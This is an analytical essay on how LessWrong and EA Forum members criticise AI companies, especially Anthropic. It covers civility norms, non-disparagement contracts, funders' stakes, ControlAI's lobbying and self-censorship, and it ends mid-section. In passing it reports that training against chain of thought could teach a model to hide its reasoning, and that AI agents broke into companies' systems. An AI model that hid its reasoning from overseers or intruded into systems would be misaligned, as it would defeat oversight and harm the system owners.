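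An Anthropic researcher, apparently Sam Marks, wrote in the thread about norms that he always appreciates Greenblatt's criticism of the company and often finds it useful. He is only one reader, and he chose to be in the thread, but his comment is direct evidence that a company's staff will listen to a serious accusation if it comes without abuse.

Criticism of this kind may also get results. In autumn 2025 Greenblatt complained that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI did not disclose whether they trained their models against the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Some such training could teach a model to hide what it is doing. He took Anthropic's silence as slight evidence that it did train this way and preferred not to admit it, and he wanted companies to "feel some heat" for withholding such information. Anthropic then clarified the matter in its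 report on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it may have planned to do so anyway, and Greenblatt thanked the company.

Some accusations are hard to make politely because they concern a person's honesty. In the discussion of Anthropic's changed policy, one member called such policies play-acting for public relations. Greenblatt mostly agreed that the policy was toothless, but he thought that Anthropic's employees believed in it and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, probably did too. Another member, who expected Anthropic's leaders to be better than average in many ways, argued that their integrity was "no match for the forces" now testing it. For someone deciding whether to trust the company, this criticism is about as damning as an accusation of bad faith, but it doesn't require evidence about anyone's motives.

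Critics can often replace a claim about character with a claim about incentives. But if an executive really had lied, readers would then learn about the pressure on him and not about the lie.

### What keeps company employees away

Marks, speaking only for himself, listed reasons he doesn't post more on LessWrong. The most important is that he is busy, which different norms wouldn't change. Colleagues waiting for his work can even see that he is commenting instead.

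His next complaint was that members mix advocacy with technical discussion. He said that when he joins a thread to discuss a particular point, people stop being curious about it, assume they are right, and start trying to get Anthropic to behave differently. They also assume he shares the company's view, even when he disagrees with it or is unsure. He suggested that members discuss the technical point for longer and then state the stakes openly, for example by writing that if they are right, Anthropic is making a mistake.

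This would take critics little effort, but the two questions are not always easy to separate. Suppose a member argues that a safety test misses a certain kind of deception. The technical question is whether it does, and the practical question is whether Anthropic should have released a model on the basis of that test. If the discussion ends with the technical question, Anthropic gets free advice and the critic never finds out what the company will do about it. But people may never establish whether the test is faulty if they go straight to discussing the release.

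Marks also finds some members unnecessarily rude, and he worries about readers who search his comments for damaging quotations. His nightmare is writing something that people take as reassurance about Anthropic and later feel misled by, so he writes defensively, which takes time. Better manners would do little to ease his fear of misleading people, since a polite reader can also mistake an employee's opinion for a company promise.

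An OpenAI researcher went further and asked people who want to penalise company employees socially to do it somewhere other than LessWrong. The researcher said that rudeness would not make them leave OpenAI, but it might make them stop visiting the site. They thought it would be unhealthy if all the safety discussion that affects leading models took place inside the companies.

The researcher is probably right about the effect on people who already have the job. But social costs could still influence a student who is considering an offer from OpenAI and cares what friends on LessWrong think. Following the request would help protect the conversation with current employees, but it would mean giving up some influence over future ones.

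A reply, apparently by Oliver Habryka, rejected the idea that LessWrong exists only for intellectual discussion. Members work out their positions on many subjects there, and what they write affects decisions at many organisations. He thought it obvious that people should gain or lose standing for what they do, on or off the site, but agreed that not every post should become a discussion of people's relationship to the companies.

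The participants disagree less than the tone of the exchange suggests. Marks thinks it is legitimate to censure AI developers if you believe they are doing harm, though he would prefer people to do it on X or at least in separate threads. Another participant agreed that censure should stay out of technical discussions, but objected to a broader wish to explain every dispute about AI as an honest mistake. In the participant's experience, such explanations have often been an effective way of "sweeping real conflicts under the rug".

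A rule about where to censure people favours the companies if it confines censure to places few people will read, but not if LessWrong has another prominent place for it. The moderators choose what goes on the front page, so they would largely decide whether the rule favours the companies.

### Why employees get questions meant for their bosses

One member suggested a different solution to Marks's problem, which was for Anthropic's leaders to choose a place where they would reliably answer general criticism, such as a comment section on Amodei's blog or a question-and-answer session on LessWrong every three months. Members could then take off-topic complaints there, and this member promised to support keeping other discussions on topic. Until such a place existed, the member expected the criticism to come up in those discussions.

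This seems the most useful suggestion in the thread. Marks wants people to treat him as a normal person, not as one of Anthropic's "many faces". But the people who set the company's policy are rarely available, so critics question the employees they can reach. A junior employee then has to defend other people's decisions, often without permission to discuss them.

Amodei does sometimes answer critics, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers his response to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. But an executive who answers only occasionally can choose the critic and the subject, and the member's proposal would work only if the leaders did not avoid the strongest objections. Anthropic has reason to hesitate, because anything Amodei wrote in such a session could reach investors, regulators and lawyers suing the company, who may read it less charitably than LessWrong's members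 do. Still, refusing does harm, mostly to Anthropic's own employees.

### What the argument over Greenpeace rests on

In the other thread, Gabriel Alfour also asked for hostility without rudeness. He wanted his readers to recognise enemies more quickly but remain cordial, polite and professional with them. He and his critic disagreed about rigor, in particular whether someone who criticises an organisation must supply sources.

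Alfour's only source was a letter to the US Congress that Greenpeace USA had signed with more than 600 other organisations. The critic pointed out that the letter was mainly about fossil fuels, and that an organisation may sign a joint letter without agreeing with every line. The critic would have accepted the introduction to Greenpeace's Wikipedia page as enough evidence that the group opposes nuclear power. But to call Greenpeace an enemy, Alfour would have to show that it does the climate more harm than good.

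Alfour had defined an enemy as a group whose interests are in lasting conflict with one's own, with neither side expecting to reconcile soon. By that definition, Greenpeace could be an enemy of nuclear power's supporters and still do the climate a lot of good, so the critic was partly asking for proof of a claim Alfour had not made. But Alfour also wrote that every additional dollar for Greenpeace was a net loss, and that claim needs evidence about Greenpeace's overall effect. Another commenter found arguments for Greenpeace's side in five minutes of searching. One was that a rich country might pay a poor country's dictator to let it ruin that country's environment.

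Alfour's larger worry was that such a rule makes a whole community think too well of other people and organisations. His critic thought that political groups nearly always think too badly of them, and that asking for sources improves criticism without softening it.

Their disagreement depends on how many false accusations members would post, a number neither of them supplied. Suppose an organisation has done ten good things and ten bad ones, and members would post about all of them, along with *N* false accusations. A rule requiring sources would stop all of the false accusations, but also half of the true ones, because the members making them lack documents or time.

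- With the rule, readers learn of ten good things and five bad ones, so the number of bad things is five too low.
- Without the rule, readers hear of ten good things and 10 + *N* bad ones, so the number of bad things is *N* too high.

The rule gives readers the more accurate count if *N* is greater than five. Alfour in effect assumes that *N* is small, while his critic assumes it is large. *N* could also differ between targets, since a community might invent many faults in a campaign group it dislikes and few in a company where its members have friends.

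The critic also assumes that people asked for sources will go and find them. This takes a few minutes for claims about Greenpeace, which campaigns in public, but is much harder for claims about AI companies, because the companies hold most of the relevant records. The critic suggested that Alfour could have avoided the problem by writing about a fictional organisation. That would work for a general lesson about enemies, but not for a complaint about OpenAI.

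Alfour also assumes that readers form their view of an organisation by adding up what they read. Readers who know that criticism has to meet a higher standard than praise could correct for this by giving more weight to the criticism that does appear and less to the praise. Some LessWrong regulars may do this, but newcomers probably won't.

### Showing a company the criticism first

As an example of normal behaviour among researchers, Greenblatt said that for many kinds of concern they email a paper's author first, and post publicly only if the author does not fix the problem. Marks, who would have received some of those emails, disagreed and preferred that people post a comment instead. Another member also favoured posting publicly.

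Under a wider version of this norm, critics would show a draft to any organisation they criticise before publishing it. This can prevent mistakes, since the organisation may know of a document that answers the complaint. Readers may also get the criticism and the reply on the same day, instead of an accusation that goes unanswered for a week.

The critic and the readers bear the delay. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the draft contains a mistake. Let *e* be the share of drafts with a serious error that the organisation would correct, and *d* the number of days' notice. Let *L* be the harm done by publishing such an error, measured in days of delay to a sound criticism. Notice is worth giving when

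*eL* > (1 − *e*)*d*.

If 30% of drafts contain such an error, a week's notice is worthwhile as long as publishing an error does more harm than delaying a sound criticism by about 16 days. If only 5% do, publishing an error must do more harm than a 133-day delay, or a 38-day delay if the notice is only two days. This assumes that the organisation catches every error and that each day of delay does equal harm.

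Notice therefore makes most sense for claims based on rumour or guesses about what happened inside an organisation. It makes little sense when the critic quotes a document the company published, as Greenblatt did when he criticised Anthropic's policy change. Delay is also more harmful just before a product launch or a vote on a law, when readers have a decision to make.

The norm suits criticism of research better than criticism of conduct. Everyone benefits when an author quietly fixes a faulty calculation in a paper, but when a company has broken a promise, a quiet fix can hide what the public needs to know. The company can also use the time before the criticism is published to prepare a defence or to announce a change as if it had already planned it.

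Advance notice of criticism helps small organisations more than large ones. An unexpected accusation may take up a small charity's whole week, whereas a large AI company has communications staff to deal with it. A norm that developed to protect overworked charities could end up giving the same courtesy to some of the world's most valuable companies, which don't have to show their own announcements to critics before publishing them.

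Carlsmith (2025) showed *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post explaining his career move, to the communications staff of both organisations before he published it. He disclosed this in the post and said that he spoke only for himself. Readers cannot tell whether the staff asked for changes, but they can allow for the possibility. Critics who give companies advance notice could disclose it in the same way.

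### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories wrote that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself and escapes human control, yet "races to build it first". They accused the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". In *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. They also reported that the share sale had raised a record sum of over $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion.

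The signatories rarely agree about anything to do with AI, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. They include Nate Soares and the leaders of several groups that want AI development paused or stopped, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Gary Marcus, a critic of exaggerated claims about AI, and Émile Torres, who campaigns against the ideologies behind much of the worry about extinction, also signed.

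They could all sign because the text does not commit them to any view of how dangerous AI is. It attributes the warning about losing control to Anthropic and then accuses the company of ignoring it. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary can make that accusation as easily as someone who expects extinction. The signatures therefore show that distrust of Anthropic is widespread but provide little evidence about the risk from AI.

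The statement is very hostile but only slightly rude, under Greenblatt's distinction between the two. The only insults are its title, which is a pun on hatred of humanity, and the signatories' description of Anthropic's conduct as a "reckless attempt to amass power".

The statement's rigour varies from one charge to the next. Readers can check the charge that Anthropic weakened its safety pledges. Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the statement, cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The change that Greenblatt criticised in 2025 also supports the charge. The signatories' claim that the company did this "quietly" is weaker, because Anthropic has an official page that tracks updates to the policy, as one cynical commenter under Greenblatt's post conceded.

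The charge about lobbying is harder to assess, because "self-serving" describes a motive. Mowshowitz found a leaked draft bill from Anthropic stronger in some ways than a rival proposal and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. A company might have written much the same bill whether it wanted a single national standard for good reasons or wanted to escape strict state laws.

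The signatories' main conclusion is the least precise part of their argument, since "safe" could mean safe enough to trust with superintelligence or only safer than OpenAI. Mowshowitz wrote that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. A reader could therefore accept the conclusion and also prefer Anthropic to all its rivals.

Someone defending Anthropic could call the statement an isolated demand for rigor, because the company's rivals are racing too. The organisers anticipated this and explained that only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company. That is a fair reason to hold Anthropic to its own words, but it doesn't show that its rivals are safer. Some signatories also have business interests in AI, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another company, River AI.

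The Center for AI Safety was not entirely clear about its part in the statement. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it announced that it had "joined" a coalition in signing the statement. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in the Center's newsletter that it had led the statement. People who read only the announcement could have thought the campaign was more spontaneous than it was.

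Anthropic does not appear to have replied in public. That fits the complaint that its critics have nowhere to get an answer, but given the timing, it may also be because securities law restricts what a company can say while selling shares to the public.

The statement does not seem to have prompted a large discussion on LessWrong or the EA Forum. In a way it was what the OpenAI researcher had asked for, an attempt to impose social penalties somewhere other than LessWrong. Related criticism did appear on LessWrong within days, and two posts from that month suggest how users there received it.

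Nate Soares published the first, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, on 19 November under his username, So8res (2026). He called the company's communications "slimy" and linked to an article with video clips to support this. In one interview, Amodei was asked whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, and by Soares's account Amodei changed the subject to an employee who had recently resigned. Soares said he was unsure whether it could be right to build a dangerous technology because you expect to do it more safely than others, but certain that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

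Ten days later, CA23 (2026) took a different approach in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*. The post begins with six arguments in the company's favour, including that its models are better behaved than OpenAI's and that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23 then calls the strategy deeply flawed. CA23 thinks Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for safety research. CA23 objects that the lead would probably last less than a month.

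Both posts appeared on LessWrong's front page, where the site's guidelines ask authors to explain and not to persuade, even though CA23 advises Anthropic's employees on what they should do. In practice, the guideline does not keep strong criticism of Anthropic off the front page, at least when it comes with reasons. Soares's post had 35 karma on the day he posted it, and CA23 had 111 by the day after posting. LessWrong's voters may prefer critics who first give the other side's case, or the difference could have nothing to do with tone, since Soares's post was mainly a link to an article elsewhere and CA23 was a long original essay.

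### Which way the forums lean

Alfour's best evidence for a bias towards the companies is a LessWrong thread from about two years before ChatGPT's release, in which somebody asked whether OpenAI was doing more good than harm. The top answer concluded that people who take safety seriously should consider working there. In the next answer, Ben Pace was happy that OpenAI supported safety researchers such as Paul Christiano, but he also saw an obvious case that the company was doing harm by trying to reach human-level AI as fast as possible.

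Christiano worked at OpenAI on training models with human feedback, a method that later helped make ChatGPT possible. Alfour counts both this work and Yudkowsky's introduction of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel as help for AI companies. He argues that if members had seen OpenAI as an enemy, they would have expected it to use any research, including safety research, to build more powerful AI. His critic answered that whether someone should work at a company is largely a separate question from whether the company does harm overall.

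These examples show that prominent members helped the companies, but not that norms of civility or rigor were the cause. The members who recommended jobs at OpenAI may have thought that careful people would do some good there. To support Alfour's explanation, somebody would have to find criticism of OpenAI from those years that members withheld or voted down because it was impolite or lacked sources. This help is also poor evidence of what the forums are like now, since much of the present hostility toward the companies developed after people saw how they behaved.

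The AI safety community still has personal and financial ties to the companies. Carlsmith moved from a major funder of AI safety work to a job shaping the character of Anthropic's models. Greenblatt once worked as a contractor at Anthropic to get better access to its models for an experiment. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, as all the founders had. If many employees made that pledge, some of the money may reach organisations whose staff post on the forums. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the effective altruism movement as a whole has grown too close to the companies.

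Ties like these give people a motive to soften their criticism, and some may do so, but the ties do not determine what anyone writes. Greenblatt criticised Anthropic's security policy after working there, and his reputation for fairness among the company's staff may have made the criticism more effective.

The forums' recent posts mostly suggest the opposite. One on the EA Forum called Anthropic untrustworthy unless its governance changes. According to the summary in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, its author described the company's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust as weak, opaque and open to investor influence. Citing former employees, the author also accused a co-founder of "a straightforward lie" about the company's non-disparagement agreements. The EA Forum evidently allows accusations of dishonesty when they come with evidence.

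Greenblatt guessed that people on LessWrong tend to be too pessimistic about Anthropic's leaders, while Anthropic's employees tend to be too optimistic. He was less confident about the LessWrong members, but thought they were at least too pessimistic about the leaders' intentions. One member replied that intentions matter less than a company's willingness to take dangerous steps to gain power, and that he now trusted Google DeepMind slightly more than Anthropic. Greenblatt's view is informed, and he often criticises Anthropic, but it is one person's estimate and assumes that he knows how good the leaders really are.

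An AI company employee in the thread about norms found LessWrong much less hostile than X and admired how welcoming it was. The employee couldn't imagine a vegan forum letting a meat company's staff post, even staff who worked on humane treatment. This is some evidence that AI company employees can get a fair hearing on LessWrong, though those who found it unbearable would have left before the thread began.

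The evidence suggests that LessWrong's discussion of Anthropic is now more critical than friendly, and that its norms do not stop readers from seeing harsh criticism. There is less evidence about the EA Forum. Neither forum's treatment of Anthropic is much evidence of how it treats OpenAI, which Alfour's critic thought members liked even less, or sceptics, who may distrust both the companies and their fiercest critics. A community can also be biased both for and against a company, if its members upvote attacks on it but still advise their friends to work there.

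The posts that count against a bias in the companies' favour include only what people chose to publish. An employee with shares in Anthropic, or a researcher hoping for a grant from one of its founders, could have written something harsher and not published it.

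## Arguments softened or withheld before anyone moderates them

A norm can keep an argument off a forum without anyone enforcing it. A researcher who expects readers to call her alarmist may write "societal risks from advanced AI" when she means that everyone could die, or may decide not to post at all. If people are good at predicting what moderators would remove, a very strict norm can produce as few removals as a very lax one.

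Even a small risk can keep people quiet. A former grantmaker asked on the EA Forum whether honest criticism of one's managers is worth a 3% chance that they will resent it. At those odds, the criticism isn't worth making if the harm to the critic from resentment would be more than about 32 times the benefit to her otherwise (0.97/0.03). She may therefore be sensible to stay quiet even if she thinks her managers would almost certainly take it well.

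The evidence about this comes mostly from what people say about themselves, and from what happened when somebody ignored the supposed norm.

### Soares on shame

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in the institute's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that listeners take their cue from the speaker. They will treat the belief that AI will kill everyone as shameful if she acts ashamed of it, but are more likely to take it seriously if she presents the threat as obvious and serious. He uses "courage" to mean stating one's real worry in plain words, which he considers compatible with politeness.

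Soares's best example is a dinner with an elected official. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest thing any of them said was that future AIs might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a bigger worry, that self-improving AI could wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. The guests had misjudged their audience, but the story doesn't show that a speaker's embarrassment makes listeners dismissive, because the official already believed in the danger and the timid remark didn't change that.

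He also cites the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But few of the famous people they emailed without an introduction replied, most people who work in AI declined to comment, and members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public. That may be changing a little. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) report in a post marking the book's first anniversary, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January.

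Soares and a friend who had helped draft SB 1047 drew different lessons from the governor's veto of it. The California bill would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to write openly about extinction and to include tougher rules. After the veto, his friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it had been too timid. He reasoned that politicians suspected an attempt to protect big companies from competition, because people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports. He conceded that the veto was consistent with both views.

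Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, doubted in the comments that the effect was large. Soares had suggested that people sound hesitant to officials because they are focused on whether the risk is 25% or 90%, and forget that they consider the situation reckless either way. Shlegeris knew nobody who did this. He read the dinner story as evidence about which beliefs go over well rather than how to express them, and he attributed politicians' new interest almost entirely to improvements in AI. He said that people he knew who had worked on SB 1047 would happily call it ridiculous that companies faced no rules that might "help mitigate extreme risks from their work".

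Soares answered that this wording was itself timid. If a car is heading for a cliff, he said, a passenger shouts "stop" and does not propose a discussion of gravity risks. His answer is persuasive only if the speaker thinks the cliff is that close. Another commenter, who put the risk closer to 25%, said he could not honestly tell people that AI development "should stop", because a badly planned halt could make things worse, so hedging was part of his claim. He compared demanding a stop to the way Iranian leftists confidently demanded an end to the Shah's rule without knowing what would replace it. But he agreed that it is easy to leave out the wish that nobody were building the technology, and said he had sometimes done so.

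Other readers wrote more directly about holding back. The person who featured the essay on LessWrong wrote that they had been more cautious about their views than they now wished, and that others' advice was a significant reason. An author of a policy report, mostly written in 2023, recalled strong resistance behind the scenes to words like "extinction" and even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks). The author thought bluntness would often have been counterproductive then but no longer was in 2025. Soares's friend made a similar point about SB 1047.

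These accounts make it likely that some people softened what they said for reasons other than doubt, but they don't show how common this was. Nobody in the thread had compared the same message delivered confidently and sheepishly, which would be necessary to support Soares's claim about shame.

### ControlAI's approach to lawmakers

In February 2026, Gabriel Alfour, whose attack on Greenpeace started one of the LessWrong disputes, accused most groups working on AI policy of acting as if persuading lawmakers were the difficult step in political change. He said this makes them worry about looking respectable and stay inside the "Overton window", the range of ideas that politicians consider acceptable. Alfour devised the strategy of ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI. He divides political change into four steps: getting lawmakers' attention, informing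 them, persuading them, and giving them something to do. He thinks persuasion is the easiest, because lawmakers also want to stay alive and most of them had never heard the argument.

Alfour used the name "the Spectre" for whatever keeps producing alternatives to telling people about extinction. He blamed people's fears, a taste for overly clever plans, and the community's ties to AI companies, rather than a person or a conspiracy. He wrote that each alternative can look reasonable, but that together they delayed informing the public by ten years. Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians could not hear about extinction or binding regulation. It went ahead anyway, and in little more than a year it had briefed over 150 British lawmakers and 112 had backed its campaign.

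In its report on 2025, ControlAI describes meeting lawmakers "without mincing words". The statement it asks them to sign is gentler. The statement attributes the warning about extinction to Nobel laureates, scientists and company executives, so a lawmaker could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely. It also says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems but not a ban.

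One commenter counted about 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112, which is about 5% of the 650 MPs. The rest sat in the House of Lords, which has less power, or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. That same month, 33 MPs had signed a motion about chatbots posing as people. The commenter looked up five of the signatories at random and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about the dangers of superintelligence. Another reader said that getting lawmakers' attention may be enough for them to sign a vague statement, but they would need to be persuaded before passing a law that stops companies making money.

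Alfour replied that he had only wanted to show that the experts were wrong about what politicians would listen to. The signatures support that, but they are much weaker evidence for his harsher claim that people who choose other approaches are avoiding the truth. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, or advises a government on how to test them, may honestly think this work will reduce the risk more than a petition.

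ControlAI once campaigned against deepfakes. Alfour lists that campaign among the short projects ControlAI took on to get funding before it could concentrate on extinction. Habryka called the campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down, a charge Alfour rejected. If Habryka was right, ControlAI did what Soares warns against by talking about a more acceptable worry instead of the real one.

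The campaign had grown since February to 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so the number of MPs had risen to about 46, or 7% of the Commons. After a meeting, roughly half the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed. lgonza also compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and found its recruitment among the fastest. The nearest equivalent, a campaign for a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year, compared with a rate of about 94 for ControlAI. lgonza and a co-author disclose that they belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded.

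In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) reports briefing over 135 lawmakers in Canada since July 2025, largely alone. More than 40, or roughly 9% of Canada's about 428 federal lawmakers, now publicly support a similar statement.

British politicians have also backed a stronger demand. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister to support it. The government refused. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI drew up the bill and that private members' bills like it very rarely become law.

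The letter's signatories asked for a specific prohibition, which partly answers the objection about vague statements. It is less clear that blunt speaking persuaded them. AI agents had broken into other companies' systems that July, and Shlegeris would probably say that events like this persuaded them. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, was already reporting that month that politicians in London increasingly thought it should be.

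ControlAI could test the effect of bluntness by randomly giving some lawmakers its usual briefing and others a softer one that leaves out extinction. If the blunt briefing persuaded 48% and the soft one 35%, about 200 briefings of each kind would probably reveal the difference. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports that the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries, which would have been enough for this test. But ControlAI would have had to give half of them a message it considers evasive, which is a fair reason not to run the test.

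Reaching backbenchers is also different from reaching the people who set policy. In government disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza found 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered others by almost nine to one. A more respectable tone might get campaigners a few more meetings with ministers, but it would not give them the companies' staff or money.

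### Blunt claims and extreme tactics

People who advise caution often say that radicals harm their own cause. Experiments on social movements partly support this, but they are mostly about what activists do, not how frankly activists describe a danger.

*The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments in which people read about either moderate protests or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The protests were by movements such as animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. The extreme protests reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five. Readers found the extreme actions immoral and identified less with the people who took them, largely regardless of their earlier views on the issue.

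Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg then studied movements with more than one faction, in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). Across two experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change, people supported a moderate group more when the same movement also had a radical one. The moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. The radicals' tactics produced this effect, but a radical agenda alone did not.

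Together, the experiments suggest that an extreme group may lose support for itself while gaining some for its moderate allies. Neither paper tested a polite person saying that AI will probably kill everyone. That is a radical claim without a radical tactic, so the results give little reason to expect it to provoke a backlash or help more moderate campaigners. The experiments also measured what members of the public said shortly after reading a description. A lawmaker who hears the same warning from several people over a year may react differently.

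The findings apply better to a proposal in the comments on Soares's essay. One participant wanted people to stigmatise AI company staff and call them evil, as earlier movements had stigmatised slavery and landmines. Someone who works on alignment at OpenAI replied that he was open to other views but would not accept comparisons with Nazis, and that radicals often delay the causes they support. A third participant, who had protested outside the companies, thought their staff might be committing an atrocity but would not call them evil. He feared misjudging a person's character, since such an accusation is hard to take back.

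In that last case, the speaker held back a judgement because he was unsure of it, not for strategic reasons, and readers lost nothing. A count of softened statements would include his along with those of people who hid what they firmly believed.

### Contracts that forbid criticism

Some people stay silent because they signed a contract. A confidentiality agreement covers only private information, but a non-disparagement agreement bars someone from criticising the company, even politely and using only public facts. Changing a forum's norms about tone would not release anyone from either agreement.

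In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from the promise, except where it was mutual.

That summer, Habryka wrote in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign secret non-disparagement agreements, but he could not share his evidence. A strict sourcing rule might have forced him to keep quiet, and the contracts he was describing were the reason sources were scarce.

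Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in the same thread that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity, but had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June, that anyone who had signed could now say so, and that the company would not enforce the terms against people raising safety concerns. He added that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention the terms.

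Habryka said this appeared to be "a straightforward lie", an accusation an EA Forum author later repeated. The agreements he had seen explicitly forbade any mention of the agreements themselves. A former employee confirmed that their own agreement had done the same, but guessed that McCandlish might not have known. Anthropic later released that person from the whole agreement, but its position on everyone else remained unclear. The company also said it would continue to honour its other obligations, such as mutual agreements.

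One person who left Anthropic in 2023 and one current employee said that nobody had offered them such terms. The founder of another company said that both clauses are standard in severance letters, and that refusing to sign usually means giving up a few weeks' or months' extra pay. Someone at OpenAI could have lost far more. Even the former employee who left in 2022 and confirmed the secrecy did not think Anthropic had acted that badly.

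These contracts mislead readers more when they are secret. Suppose 20 people leave a company, ten of them with serious complaints. Twelve of the 20, including six of those ten, have signed secret agreements, and the other eight say what they think. Readers hear four complaints and conclude that a fifth of the 20 were unhappy. If they knew about the agreements, they would count only the eight who were free to speak, and correctly conclude that half were.

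The exception for safety concerns helps, but a former employee has to judge which complaints qualify. A complaint that managers misled staff about a product launch might concern safety, or only honesty. If a mistake could lead to a lawsuit, a cautious person will say less than the company would permit.

### Funders with shares in AI companies

Money can affect many more people than contracts do, including researchers who have never worked for a company. The former grantmaker who wrote about discomfort on the EA Forum said that effective altruism has few funders and that their opinions seem highly correlated. Upsetting one can therefore feel like a lifetime ban from almost every senior position. Funders made him nervous even though he knew many of them personally.

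Several of these funders have had stakes in Anthropic. When the company announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds a lot of AI safety work, as the lead investor. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's grants, also invested. At the initial valuation in Anthropic's share sale, a 0.1% holding would be worth $1.5 billion, more than Coefficient Giving was expected to spend on AI risk this year.

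A successful campaign to stop Anthropic would make donors' stakes in the company worth much less. A researcher who depends on those donors might leave a recommendation to stop Anthropic out of a report without anyone asking her to. She might also be wrong about what they want. Jaan Tallinn, for example, has a stake in Anthropic but has supported people who want its work halted. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised a well-known call in 2023 for a pause in AI development.

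Critics of the companies have reason to worry about funding, and so do people who doubt longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future should be a key moral priority. One commenter on the grantmaker's post often met people who did not find it plausible but had decided that saying so was not smart, because they had little to gain and might have much to lose. The same pressure could silence a sceptic whose grant comes from a foundation worried about extinction, or Cremer's colleagues, who feared that her paper would upset funders.

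A philosopher who writes a blog criticising effective altruism described a better experience in the same thread. He said that effective altruists keep inviting him to speak and often read his criticisms to the end, and he found them more open than many other communities he belongs to, including other highly educated ones. But he admitted that he had sometimes been frightened, and he could not speak for critics in weaker positions.

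### Misjudging colleagues

People may also censor themselves because they misjudge what others think. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. If most members of a group privately hold an opinion but each believes the others reject it, nobody voices it, and each member takes the silence as a sign that the others do reject it.

In 2024, the software company AE Studio asked more than 100 alignment researchers for their own views and for their predictions of how the field as a whole would answer, to see where the two differed. Some of the predictions were wrong. For example, respondents expected their colleagues to see more conflict between making AI safe and making it more capable than those colleagues reported. A researcher with an idea that might do both could have kept it to herself because she overestimated how many colleagues would disapprove.

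The survey's respondents were volunteers, and it did not ask whether they felt free to criticise Anthropic or to call the risk of extinction small. A survey designed to detect withheld opinions would ask forum members what they believe, whether they would post it under their own names, and how many others they think agree. It would also need to ask what they fear, since an employee who fears a lawsuit and a newcomer who fears downvotes would both say they would not post.

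## How to tell an epistemic standard from gatekeeping

An epistemic standard makes a community's beliefs more accurate and applies equally to every conclusion. Gatekeeping excludes a person or view for reasons other than the quality of the argument. People who enforce a rule nearly always think of it as a standard, so asking them won't settle which it is. Researchers who study journals, banks and the police have the same problem, and some of their methods could work on a forum. Five tests are useful, though each can mislead.

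### Reversal: flip the conclusion

The most direct test flips an argument's conclusion, leaves the rest alone and checks whether readers change their opinion of its quality.

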